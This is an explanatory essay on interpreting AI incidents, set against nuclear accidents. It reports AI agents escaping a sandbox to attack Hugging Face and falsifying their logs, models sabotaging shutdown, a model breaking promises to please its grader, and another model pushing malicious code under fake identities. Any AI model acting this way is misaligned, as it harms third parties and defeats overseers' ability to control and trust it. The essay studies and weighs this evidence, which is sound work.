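Several writers who reject the word "rogue" still see a danger. In the Techdirt article, Glyn Moody calls the word an unhelpful anthropomorphism but describes the incidents as worrying. *The AIs Are Not Going Rogue* (Archer, 2026) has the subtitle "But they still pose risks." Arguments over the word can therefore make the two sides look further apart than they are.

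### Powerful tools or unreliable ones

Some critics think the public is afraid of the wrong thing. *What Actually Matters About AI Right Now* (Hayes, 2026) retells a CNN report about an American intelligence analyst who relied on an AI tool and wrongly concluded that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying material for nuclear weapons. The analyst used AI again to turn the finding into a credible-looking report, and US planes were in the air before the mistake was discovered. Hayes writes that "a machine was wrong, and human beings believed it", and the incident did not involve an AI agent escaping human control.

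This is a real danger, and arguably a more immediate one than a takeover. People who look only at escapes would miss it. But it doesn't mean the escapes reveal weak systems. The July attack combined skill with confusion, according to iTnews' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack mixed technical brilliance with incoherent noise*. The agents left harmless test code all over Hugging Face's network, and it looked so much like malware that the company rebuilt machines it could not be sure about. It eventually rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure. The whole attack was also based on a mistake, because the agents were trying to defeat a check that did not exist.

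An unreliable system would be expected to make mistakes like these, but not to gain administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. The agents could do difficult things but could not be trusted to do the right ones, which is roughly what worries people about loss of control. Because the agents were capable, their poor judgement brought down part of another company's business instead of just wasting time.

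### Was it staged?

Others distrust the reports altogether. When a journalist posted on Bluesky about a report that an OpenAI agent had left notes on how to escape the company's controls, one user replied that this was "basically a marketing pitch". The journalist's later column, Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, dismisses the idea as ridiculous. (The journalist discloses having a fiancé who works at Anthropic.) Skeptics on the American right more often suspect that someone wants a pretext for regulation. The headline of Kyrylenko (2026), *The “Rogue AI” Scare*, in The New American, includes the question "Threat, Hype, or New Globalist Push?"

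OpenAI is unlikely to have staged these incidents for publicity, because a company doing that would want to announce them, and OpenAI has been accused of hiding them. It admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack five days after Hugging Face disclosed it, according to *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* (Willison, 2026). It also appears to have known about the German wiki for months without disclosing it. An angry forum post, *The swarm has made me feel AI risk in my bones*, accuses the company of revealing things only when outsiders force it to, though that may be unfair to the later disclosures.

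The milder charge, that people made use of a real event, is plainly true. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), which opposes most regulation, had argued in June that many players benefit from a sense of crisis and that alarm can make commercial sense for the dominant firms. The day after OpenAI's admission, two members of Congress unveiled an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require large AI companies to report safety incidents and to be able to shut their systems down. A bill like that takes more than a day to draft, so its sponsors had almost certainly been waiting for an occasion to introduce it, but this doesn't cast doubt on the incident itself.

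### Who gains from which account

Political scientists call this kind of dispute a "framing contest". *Crisis Exploitation* (2009), by Arjen Boin, Paul 't Hart and Allan McConnell, describes how parties compete after a crisis to establish how severe it was, what caused it and who is to blame. Some play the event down as bad luck, some treat it as a threat to arrangements they want to defend, and others treat it as proof that those arrangements have to change. Governments tend to act on the account that wins.

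Klonick, for example, objects that a kill switch is a remedy for a machine too powerful to stop, whereas OpenAI could have stopped its agents at any time had it known what they were doing. Klonick would prefer independent audits of how companies contain their tests, mandatory reporting, and liability for harm to third parties. The bill's reporting requirement fits Klonick's diagnosis much better than its title does.

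OpenAI has reasons both to play up the danger and to play it down. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that investors take the company's stories of danger as signs of power. Klonick uses the historian Lee Vinsel's term "criti-hype" for warnings that double as advertising, and notes that OpenAI enrolled Hugging Face, its victim, in a programme that gives access to its defensive tools. But a frightening model can also hurt the company. Platformer points out that OpenAI promised in its safety framework to halt development if a model reached "critical" hacking ability, until it had specified adequate safeguards. Customers may also leave, and the company may face legal action. OpenAI therefore has reason to describe the agents as brilliant, the failure as hard to foresee and the danger as common to the whole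 industry, and its account of August does some of each.

Other companies also used the break-in, which a closed American model had carried out, to argue for open models. Hugging Face had needed a Chinese model to analyse the attack because the safeguards on American ones interfered with the work. Within days Nvidia, which sells AI chips, had launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to promote open models as security tools. Platformer regards the alliance as mostly a lobbying effort.

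Safety campaigners had warned of such an event for years, and it strengthened their case for funding and laws. ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligent AI, renewed its call for an international ban on developing it. People who had long called AI overhyped also had reputations to protect, and those reputations suffer less if the cause was a faulty sandbox than if it was a capable agent. Dramatic stories bring the press more readers. Ann Dooms, a professor at the Brussels university VUB, observes that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel won enormous attention by describing the agents as three successive civilisations, and that OpenAI had encouraged this way of talking.

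Views of the incidents don't divide along political lines as neatly as one might expect. The conservative Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face hack shows why we shouldn’t trust AI* concedes that "AI doomers" have a point. On the left, Futrelle's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (2026) urges readers to be afraid, while Higgins and the AI Now Institute think fear of rogue machines helps AI companies.

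People can hold to their interpretation of an incident after its facts are corrected. In June 2023 newspapers reported that an AI drone in a US Air Force simulation had "killed" its operator for interfering with its mission. The officer who had told the story soon explained that it was a thought experiment and that no such simulation had taken place. Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, recalls that critics of autonomous weapons kept their conclusion anyway. Wood also warns that engineers will learn to hide failures if every admitted failure brings demands to cancel a project. That worry is fair, but public outrage cannot explain why OpenAI kept quiet about the wiki before the public knew of any incident. Information started to come out in July because of an outsider's disclosure.

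### What a motive does to a statement

Platformer compares people who dismiss the incident because the company stood to gain financially with those who say that climate scientists are in it for the grants. But a financial motive does make the company's claim weaker evidence. Suppose a reader thinks it equally likely that the agents escaped through skill or because security was weak, and the company then says it was skill. If the company had nothing to gain, it might say so with a probability of 0.9 if it was true and 0.1 if it was false, and the reader's belief that it was skill should rise from 50% to 90%. A company about to sell shares might say so with a probability of 0.9 if it was true and 0.6 if it was false, and the reader's belief should rise only to 60%.

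Readers who learn of the company's motive to boast and conclude that security was poor are overcorrecting. The motive removes most of the statement's value as evidence of skill, but the statement would be evidence against skill only if the company were more likely to boast of skill when there was none.

Evidence from people with different motives can make up for doubts about OpenAI's own account. Hugging Face published its own reconstruction of the attack. METR took no payment from OpenAI for its investigation and, according to Techdirt, accepts no donations from employees of the leading AI companies. METR depended on OpenAI for access, and OpenAI could redact the report, but METR states that OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from the cases the report marks. OpenAI's least flattering admissions, such as that its staff dismissed an alert two weeks before the attack,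 also deserve more weight than its boasts because the company would gain little by inventing them.

Critics' claims should be discounted in the same way when they fit the critics' usual views, and a critic who speaks against type deserves extra attention. Gary Marcus is known for arguing that AI companies exaggerate what their systems can do, yet in September he was among the most alarmed. He asked readers to imagine the reaction if Chinese AI had done what OpenAI's was doing. Many Americans who readily blamed a faulty sandbox would probably have been slower to accept that explanation from a laboratory in Beijing.

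## How can investigators tell a misaligned system from a bug?

Misalignment, a badly worded task and a fault in the test environment can all produce the same log entries. The log records which commands an agent ran, and people who disagree about the cause can each fit those commands to their own explanation. For the same reason, more detail about the same event often helps less than expected. Investigators usually learn more by rerunning the scenario with one thing changed and checking whether the behaviour persists.

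Investigators list the possible causes of the behaviour and work out what change should stop it if each cause is the real one. They then recreate the situation, make one change and run it many times, because a model's output is partly random and a single run proves little.

When an agent leaves its sandbox during a programming test, investigators can change the conditions and see whether it still leaves. If it misread its instructions, explicitly forbidding it to leave should keep it in. If it mistook the outside servers for part of a simulation, proof that they are real should stop it. If it was only pursuing a high score, it should stop leaving once it learns that nothing outside can affect the score. If it keeps leaving after all these changes, the most likely cause is something it learned in training, which patching the sandbox will not remove.

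The original escape was weak evidence because several explanations made it about equally likely. A rerun is useful when those explanations predict clearly different results. Even then, the answer may not be simply "misaligned" or "bug". A model that breaks into other companies only when nobody has forbidden it is easier to manage than one that does so even when forbidden, but the missing prohibition is only part of the fault.

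### The dispute over shutdown

In 2025 researchers used this method in a public debate over whether AI models resist shutdown. Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI behaviour, gave models a series of maths problems. Partway through, a message warned that asking for the next problem would shut down the machine. Some models sabotaged the shutdown mechanism and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did so often, sometimes even when its instructions had told it to comply. One possible explanation was a drive to survive.

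Rajamanoharan and Nanda, of the Google DeepMind team that studies how models work internally, suspected that ambiguous instructions, rather than self-preservation, explained the behavior. The models had been told to finish the problems and to allow a shutdown, but not which instruction took priority. The team rebuilt the test for *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* and ran each version 1,000 times on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted a run as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem, which triggered the shutdown.

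| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| Shutdown arrives before the model can submit its answers | 7% |
| Same, but the instructions say in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Same, but the instructions also say that shutdown comes before everything else, and how to comply | 100% |
| Same, but the model also learns that it will be wiped and replaced by a newer one | 100% |
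| Original instructions, but shutdown arrives only after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The threat of replacement made no difference. It is the most informative change because a drive to survive should have been strongest there. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three versions, over 500 runs each.

Gemini's written reasoning supported the same conclusion. When it failed to comply despite the advance notice, it wrote about finishing the problems or saving its work. In 89% of those runs, it also wrote that the shutdown message might be part of the puzzle. Some of the apparent resistance was misunderstanding. Gemini sometimes did nothing because it treated inaction as the way to accept a shutdown, and the strict count scored this as a failure.

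Palisade had meanwhile run its own follow-up with clearer instructions, and resistance fell but did not disappear. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own version of the test and confirmed that it worked less well than DeepMind's. A fuller Palisade paper followed in 2026. Thorstad (2026) reports in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that it covered thirteen models, and that the three most capable, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, kept going in 88 to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the instructions put shutdown above "literally any other instruction".

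Thorstad, a philosopher, gives several reasons not to infer much about catastrophe from this. The models were doing maths problems and harming nobody, it was one study of one task, and most of the resistance came from a single model. These are good reasons, and a survival drive explains this experiment poorly. Even so, several leading models treated an order to stop as something to work around until they were told explicitly that it took priority, which is less dramatic than a survival drive but still uncomfortable. Google DeepMind classes this as an accident risk, not as misalignment.

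One commenter under the Google DeepMind post objected that a model that avoids shutdown because shutdown would interrupt its task is already reasoning in the way that worries people, since staying switched on is useful for almost any task. The commenter added that a clear instruction outweighs that reasoning on one occasion, but nobody can list every harmful shortcut in advance. One of the investigators replied that protecting a particular task is different from a general tendency to protect oneself, and that this experiment was not evidence of the general tendency. They agreed about most of what the models had done but disagreed about whether more capable models would extend the habit from one task to all tasks, which rerunning old models cannot settle.

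A thousand clean runs also cannot rule out a low rate of resistance. A model that resisted shutdown in three of every thousand runs would still have about a 5% chance of complying in all 1,000. Three in a thousand would be a reassuringly low rate for one assistant on one computer, but OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in July 2026, and at that rate about thirty of every 10,000 would resist.

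The models in this dispute are now more than a year old. Researchers at the University of California have since reported a related behaviour they call "peer preservation", in which models act to keep other models running. Fortune (2026) gives some of their possible explanations, including that the models may be copying human loyalty from their training data or may have something like a general aversion to harming other agents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face don't seem to have been trying to preserve themselves either, and their persistence was about the test. Some had sacrificed their own chances for the group, and METR found that others decided to wait when Hugging Face cut off their access.

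### Chimpanzees and control groups

The shutdown dispute illustrates a wider complaint about research on AI "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned aims. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. A chimpanzee called Washoe enchanted people by signing "water bird" on seeing a swan. The psychologist Herb Terrace later analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been cueing Nim without realising it and that Nim's longest "sentence" was sixteen signs begging for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after these findings.

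Summerfield and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, see the same habits in research on scheming. In the best-known anecdote, GPT-4 hired a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a test meant to keep out bots, and falsely claimed to be blind. People who repeat it rarely mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing for the model.

Other studies lack a proper comparison. In one, researchers instructed models to give wrong answers to dangerous questions, the models obeyed, and the paper warned governments that models might hide their abilities. The result also fits a less alarming explanation, that models follow instructions. Another study counted models that cheated at chess, but its definition of a "hack" included unexpected moves, so it may have counted bad moves as cheating.

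Summerfield and colleagues also object that the story around an experiment can frighten readers more than the behaviour does. A model told both to finish its task at all costs and to shut down may waver between the two. They suggest giving a model the same kind of conflict over which dessert to recommend. If it wavers just as much, the wavering is little evidence of a wish to survive. The Google DeepMind team ran a similar test by moving the shutdown to the end of the task, and the resistance vanished.

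The last complaint is about language. One well-known paper used forms of the word "pretending" 137 times about a model that can play any number of roles. Critics argue that a model's threats may be part of a role, just as an actor who threatens people on stage may be gentle at home.

Much of this criticism is fair, and Summerfield and colleagues take the risks seriously and want better evidence. Defenders of the early studies can point out that some made only a modest claim. Researchers who had caught a model lying about insider trading called their single scenario an "existence proof". One example is enough to prove that something can happen, but it can't show how often it will happen or whether it would happen in a less contrived setting.

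The comparison with an actor is weaker for agents, because an actor who plays a burglar takes nothing, while a model that plays a hacker while connected to a real network really does break in. The harm to the victim is the same whether or not the model was playing a role, but the distinction matters to an investigator because a role set up by the prompt should disappear when the prompt changes.

The events of July 2026 also weaken the complaint about contrived stories, since nobody wrote a scenario to tempt the agents into attacking Hugging Face. The complaint still has some force, because the impossible tasks and missing safety filters were unusual. The warning about anecdotes applies to July as well. The transcripts run to millions of words, and somebody picked out the few lines that are widely quoted, including the one in which an agent wrote "clearly unethical". The proportion of agents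 on the board that joined the attack is much better evidence than any of these quotes.

### A test of motive

A year after the chimpanzee paper, researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI published an experiment with the controls that paper recommended. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model does what its developers intend or what it believes will score well. In training, an automated grader scores a model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers want, both kinds of model behave identically, so watching them for longer doesn't help tell them apart.

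The researchers therefore changed what the model believed. They generated thousands of fictional documents, such as memos, news articles and academic papers, describing a world in which the grader prefers one style of code and the users prefer another. They trained one copy of the model on these documents and a second copy on a set with the preferences swapped. They then gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and compared the results. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents said the grader preferred, the model was following the grader's preferences over the users'.

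The documents were necessary because stating the grader's preference in the task would not have worked. Capable models may recognise such a statement as a test. In one example, GPT-5.5 recognised the test and submitted the code the user would have liked.

The two preferences also had to conflict. In early trials, the researchers told a model about only one party's preference at a time. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support EU law, and adopted the style. It appeared to be obeying EU law when it was still trying to please the leadership. Telling the model that the grader and another party disagree prevents that inference.

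Suppose the style in question is double quotation marks. Let $p$ be the share of answers that use them when the grader likes them and the other party doesn't, and let $q$ be the share when the preferences are swapped. The measure is

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} - \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

where each fraction gives the odds that an answer uses the style. A positive result means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used odds because a habit that already appears in 98% of answers has little room to rise in percentage terms.

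Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models that they had deliberately trained to please the grader, the users or the company's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of o3 that OpenAI had saved at different stages of a training run, which was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, later versions sided with the grader more on average, but their choices in conflicts between the other parties changed little.

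One experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model had promised something to a supervisor and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. Early in training, it broke the promise in 40% of runs when it believed the grader rewarded finishing, and in 24% when it believed the grader rewarded honesty. Late in training, the figures were 87% and 9%. Believing that the grader rewarded finishing rather than honesty roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise early on, and multiplied them by nearly seventy later.

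This is much stronger evidence about a motive than an incriminating line in a transcript, because the behaviour changed when the researchers changed its suspected cause. A faulty sandbox or a vague instruction cannot explain the difference, since both copies had the same task. The result also fits what OpenAI's agents did in July, when they went to great lengths to satisfy a grader they had only imagined.

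But the experiment used a narrow set of tasks and an older model, not the one behind most of that attack. The older model also lacked the safety training that a public product gets. The documents may also have affected behaviour in unintended ways. In the early version, both sets of documents made the model break promises much less often than usual, perhaps because reading so much about honesty made honesty more prominent.

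A model that breaks promises to please a grader is misaligned, though in a different way from one that seeks power or survival. A grader-pleasing model might behave well only when it expects a competent grader, which makes its good behaviour in tests hard to interpret.

### What the transcripts of a real attack are worth

Investigators of a real incident first need to find out what the system thought it was doing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which its Claude models got into real companies' systems during hacking tests. The tests told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but they had been misconfigured and it could reach the internet. If Claude believed what it was told, much of the blame belongs to whoever set up the test. If it noticed that the targets were real and carried on, the case looks more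 like misalignment. Investigators could distinguish the two by rerunning the test with stronger or weaker signs that the targets are real.

When investigators rerun an incident, the model may notice that it is being tested. In the UK institute's test, an agent running Claude Mythos 5 used fake identities to push malicious code on a real developer. Afterwards, both the institute and Anthropic found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the two organisations disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models were more aware of being tested.

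After the Hugging Face attack, outsiders could not rerun anything with the research model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it. OpenAI told METR that its own researchers could not use the model either. This was a sensible security measure, but it meant that the investigators had to reconstruct the model's motives from records.

How OpenAI selected the transcripts limited what METR could learn from them. OpenAI first supplied about 285, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. That sample could show how agents attacked, but not how many did. After METR pointed out the gaps, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board, which produced 1,196 transcripts. METR needed this larger set to work out what share of the board's users joined the intrusion. The set still leaves out most of the agents that never found the board, so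 it provides little evidence of how they differed from those that did.

METR tested how complete the records were by taking 100 random messages from the board and looking for the agents that wrote them. It concluded that the records covered well over 95% of the relevant activity on the board when counted by agent, but a little over 90% of the activity itself, because technical resets had erased parts of many transcripts.

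The agents had also tampered with the evidence. METR expects the true share of altered transcripts to be somewhat higher than the 7% it found. Skilful forgeries would be harder to spot than the crude attempts it found, but METR argues that agents would probably have left some half-successful attempts before producing a perfect one, and it found none. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, and by then agents had gained enough control of the server to edit old messages. METR thinks they probably didn't, because they had little reason to.

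The agents' written reasoning may be more reliable than the record of their actions. They worked hard to falsify that record because they expected a grader to read it, but they made no apparent effort to disguise their reasoning. One wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR found that the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive humans.

Even frank written reasoning can leave out a model's motive. Højmark and colleagues cite work by Anthropic on Claude Opus 4.8, in which a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs of attention to a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, although the model's text never mentioned one. A stated motive is therefore useful evidence, and much stronger evidence than the absence of one.

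### Who read the evidence, and on what terms

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the word fragments that models process, so METR had most of them read only by agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis and made mistakes that the researchers sometimes took a long time to catch. One agent reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts.

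GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that carried out the attack. METR found that it tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. In one case, an attacking agent proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code under a harmless-sounding description, and the agent analysing this did not plainly call it deceptive. When the researchers asked a second agent to check the analysis, it suggested that the first might have made the behaviour sound too worrying, since the other agents on the board had approved it.

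METR did not catch its analysts lying, but says it might not have noticed if they had. The direction of the bias is hard to guess because the analysts may have made the agents look both kinder and more impressive than they were. Findings based on simple counts or on messages a person can look up are therefore more reliable than findings about the agents' actual goals.

The agreement with OpenAI also shaped what METR could conclude. It listed seven questions, including one that OpenAI had asked to add about whether the nature of the hacking test had contributed to the behaviour. That was a reasonable question, and the answer was yes. But the agreement left out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour. Answers to those questions would best distinguish a lasting tendency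 from a one-off result of a badly designed test.

OpenAI's own report addressed the role of training, but METR did not check its claims. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR says a full inquiry would need outsiders to be able to run the models, reproduce the behaviour and search the training data for similar episodes. Ideally, someone would also retrain a model without the suspect data to see whether the behaviour still appeared. This would apply the rerun method to training, the cause that matters most, but it could take months.

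OpenAI also used its right to redact the report. It withheld some of what it had told METR about how it trained and used the research model, and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty, so METR had to paraphrase others. METR acknowledges in a footnote that it depends on good relations with AI companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions. METR stands by its conclusions and deserves credit for the disclosure, but readers who already distrust American AI companies will find the admission easy to quote.

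### Would the methods notice a worse problem?

Companies also use such evidence to argue that their models are safe. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) judged the risk of catastrophic harm from its models' misalignment to be low. It gave separate arguments about misalignment that would show up everywhere and misalignment that would appear only in certain contexts. It also listed the ways it could be wrong. For example, the models might be better at hiding their abilities, or might recognise tests more often, than Anthropic believes.

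Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the argument in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* and agreed with its conclusion as their best guess. They agreed mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe, not because Anthropic's training or safeguards had been shown to work. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They also saw examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, which made its monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested.

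This was a fairly quick review based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but redacted nothing. The doubt about detection is serious because a method that would produce a low risk estimate whether the risk was low or high provides little evidence that the risk is low. An argument that rests on limited capability also gets weaker with each new model, even if nothing goes wrong.

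Searching the records can also miss cases. When Anthropic first searched for cases of Claude breaking into real systems, it scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found three. Only while assembling material for METR did it discover that it had missed a batch of transcripts, which contained a fourth case, from January 2026. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and found no other case as serious.

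More access would help with many of these problems, but not all. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined the speed of research, not incidents. Anthropic let METR see a great deal of confidential material for the assessment, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative. Even people who had seen that material could plausibly interpret much of it in several ways.

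## How clear is the evidence of a reactor accident?

METR could study the Hugging Face attack only through records that OpenAI handed over. Nuclear accidents look easier to judge because they often leave physical traces that outsiders can detect and check. Radioactive dust crosses borders, so a foreign laboratory can learn a good deal from a tiny sample without the other country's cooperation.

The evidence of a reactor accident is clearer on some questions than on others. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, Swedish scientists had good answers within a day about whether something had happened, where, and what kind of event it was, but engineers still disagreed years later about what it implied for the technology.

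### An alarm in Sweden

Reactor 4 at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, exploded early on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not tell the rest of the world. At about seven on Monday morning, a radiation monitor sounded at the Forsmark nuclear plant, some 150 kilometres north of Stockholm. According to the Kyiv Post, an employee's shoes had set it off.

Forsmark's staff first suspected their own plant, but they checked all three reactors and found them clean. "We had even been inside the chimney and checked," the radiology supervisor, Lars Wahlström, recalled in an account kept by the nuclear archive Laka. The managers still evacuated about 700 people and prepared to shut one reactor down. Wahlström also telephoned Studsvik, a research centre about 200 kilometres down the coast, where managers thought the radioactivity was coming from one of their own laboratories. By the afternoon,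 Sweden's other nuclear plants had also detected radioactivity, as had Finland and Denmark, and a leak at Forsmark could not easily explain all of these detections.

The best evidence came from a network that Sweden's defence research institute ran to detect secret bomb tests. At 12.15 the institute heard about Forsmark and analysed an air filter it had just collected in Stockholm. As the Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) recounts, the ratios between several radioactive isotopes showed that a reactor accident had happened somewhere. (Isotopes are versions of an element with different masses.)

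A bomb splits atoms in less than a millionth of a second, while reactor fuel stays in use for months or years, which leaves time for further reactions. Splitting uranium produces stable caesium-133, which turns into radioactive caesium-134 if it absorbs a neutron. This happens constantly in a reactor but hardly ever in a bomb, so a large share of caesium-134 is a sign of reactor fuel. Six weeks after the accident, Swedish soil contained about 0.6 units of caesium-134 activity for every unit of caesium-137, which both bombs and reactors produce in quantity.

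Wind data narrowed the source to five Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Each morning the weather service sent the defence institute the calculated paths of air arriving at its stations. Stockholm's air that day had come over the Baltic republics, Belarus and Ukraine, which excluded every Swedish reactor. The radiation institute had these conclusions by around 13.00, about six hours after the first alarm. Air force jets then collected samples at heights of up to 12 kilometres, partly to rule out a reactor-powered satellite burning up on re-entry. A helicopter found the cloud much lower, between 200 and 1,000 metres. That evening the Soviet Union announced an accident at Chernobyl.

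This impressive work relied on instruments that Sweden had installed long before for other reasons. It also started late. Contaminated air reached Sweden on 27 April and raised the readings at some of the radiation institute's 25 permanent stations, but nobody began collecting those readings systematically until after the alarm at Forsmark.

### Operators, design or the Soviet system

Sweden's filters could not show why the reactor had exploded, so foreign experts depended on the Soviet Union for an explanation. Soviet scientists gave their first published account at a meeting in Vienna in August 1986. They blamed an extremely improbable series of violations by the operators, who had been running a test on the plant's electricity supply.

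The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), found this explanation plausible and did not try to construct alternatives. INSAG and the Soviet experts jointly prepared the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), known as INSAG-1. The report emphasized the operators' mistakes, but it also recommended that designers make reactors as invulnerable as possible to such mistakes. It warned that some of its details would probably turn out to be wrong.

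INSAG-7, the revised report published by the IAEA as *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), put much more weight on the reactor's design than the original had. Chernobyl's reactors were of a Soviet type called the RBMK, which used water for cooling and graphite to sustain the chain reaction. Water absorbs some of the neutrons that keep the reaction going, and steam absorbs far fewer. In the reactor's state on the night of the accident, more boiling sped up the reaction, which caused more boiling.

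The emergency shutdown could make this worse. To stop a reactor, operators insert rods that absorb neutrons. Most of Chernobyl's rods had a length of graphite attached below the absorbing part. When a fully raised rod started to descend, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core before the absorber got there, and the reaction there briefly sped up. INSAG-7 judged this was probably a decisive factor, although nobody knows for certain what started the final surge.

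Soviet engineers had discovered the control rod problem at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983. The chief designer told other plants about it and promised changes, but made none. A Soviet commission reported in 1991 that officials had learned of some of the reactor's defects by early June 1986, and that the papers for the Vienna meeting left them out. Outsiders worked out the rod problem by calculation. Some analysts had trouble reproducing the published power surge from the steam effect alone, so they looked for an additional cause. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod problem in 1987.

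INSAG-7 also withdrew several accusations against the operators. INSAG-1 had faulted them for running the reactor below 700 megawatts, but no rule had forbidden it. They had also disabled the emergency cooling system, but with the chief engineer's approval. INSAG-7 still criticized them, above all for starting the test at 200 megawatts when they could not reach the planned 700, and for changing the procedure on the spot.

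The argument continued after INSAG-7. An article in Nuclear Engineering International disputed an assumption about the cooling water that, its author complained, had circulated for eight years. Even the kind of explosion is open to question. PBS's *Chernobyl reactor was destroyed by a nuclear, not steam, explosion* reports that a Swedish team led by Lars-Erik De Geer concluded from xenon isotopes that the first of the two blasts was nuclear, though most people had assumed that steam caused it.

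The cause matters because each explanation implies something different about other reactors. If the operators were to blame, the Soviet Union could keep its other RBMKs running and train its staff better. If the design was to blame, the other RBMKs needed rebuilding, but reactors of other types might be fine. The European Nuclear Society points out that nobody built an RBMK outside the former Soviet Union and that its design would have kept it from being licensed elsewhere. This is a strong argument, because an accident in a reactor with unusual defects reveals little about reactors without them, just as an AI agent's escape from a flimsy sandbox reveals little about the agent.

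But INSAG-7 also blamed regulators too weak to resist pressure for production, and plants that failed to share warnings. Chernobyl's staff, for example, did not know the causes of a 1975 accident at a similar reactor in Leningrad. Such failings could occur with other reactor designs and under other political systems. Measurements of fallout cannot show whether these failings or the control rods caused the disaster. Someone who blames the rods has little reason to worry about a French reactor, but someone who blames organisations that ignore warnings would want to know how the French company handles them.

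### Kyshtym: an accident without an alarm

Chernobyl was also unusually easy to detect, because it was enormous and the wind carried fallout to a country equipped to measure it. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at Mayak, a secret Soviet plutonium plant in the southern Urals, after its cooling failed. The accident is known as the Kyshtym disaster, after a nearby town. Most of the radioactivity stayed near the tank, and the rest settled mainly along a strip of land a few hundred kilometres long, deep inside the Soviet Union. The authorities evacuated thousands of people without publicly explaining why.

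Western intelligence picked up reports of an accident, but the public heard little until 1976, when the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev mentioned it in a magazine article. The head of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story. Medvedev then went through Soviet scientific papers on how radioactivity spreads among plants and animals. The papers left out the place and the cause, but the contaminated lakes were too large for a deliberate experiment, and the species matched those of the Urals. The Soviet government acknowledged the explosion only in 1989.

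Physical evidence of the accident existed all along, and it was strong enough for Soviet ecologists to build careers studying it. But such evidence helps outsiders only if they can reach it, and for almost two decades few people abroad could say with confidence that an accident had happened.

### A flash over the ocean

On 22 September 1979, at 00.53 UTC, the American satellite Vela 6911 recorded a double flash over the South Atlantic or the Indian Ocean. The United States had built the Vela satellites to detect above-ground nuclear tests. A nuclear bomb in the atmosphere produces a double flash because the expanding shock wave briefly hides the fireball's hot interior, then becomes transparent and lets the light through again. President Jimmy Carter wrote in his diary that day that it was "either South Africa, Israel using a ship at sea, or nothing."

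Soon after the Vela event, the CIA consulted three scientists, including the physicist Richard Garwin. In *More from a Ruina-panel Member* (Garwin, 2019), he recalls answering that it was too soon to tell but that he would bet two to one on an explosion. The three reported that the signals were consistent with an explosion, and *New Evidence on 22 September 1979 Vela Event* (Burr and Cohen, 2016) later made that finding public. By January 1980, the CIA put the probability of a test at over 90%.

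Garwin also joined a White House panel of eight scientists, led by the MIT engineer Jack Ruina, which came to the opposite view. Carter's science adviser summarised its reasons in a secret memo, *Possible South Atlantic Nuclear Explosion* (Press, 1980). Nobody had found persuasive supporting evidence of a nuclear explosion, and Vela satellites had previously recorded non-nuclear flashes with some of the same features. The satellite's two light sensors had also disagreed about the second flash in a way the panel had not seen in known explosions, which suggested a source close to the satellite. The panel's best guess was that a tiny meteoroid had knocked debris off the satellite and into the sunlight.

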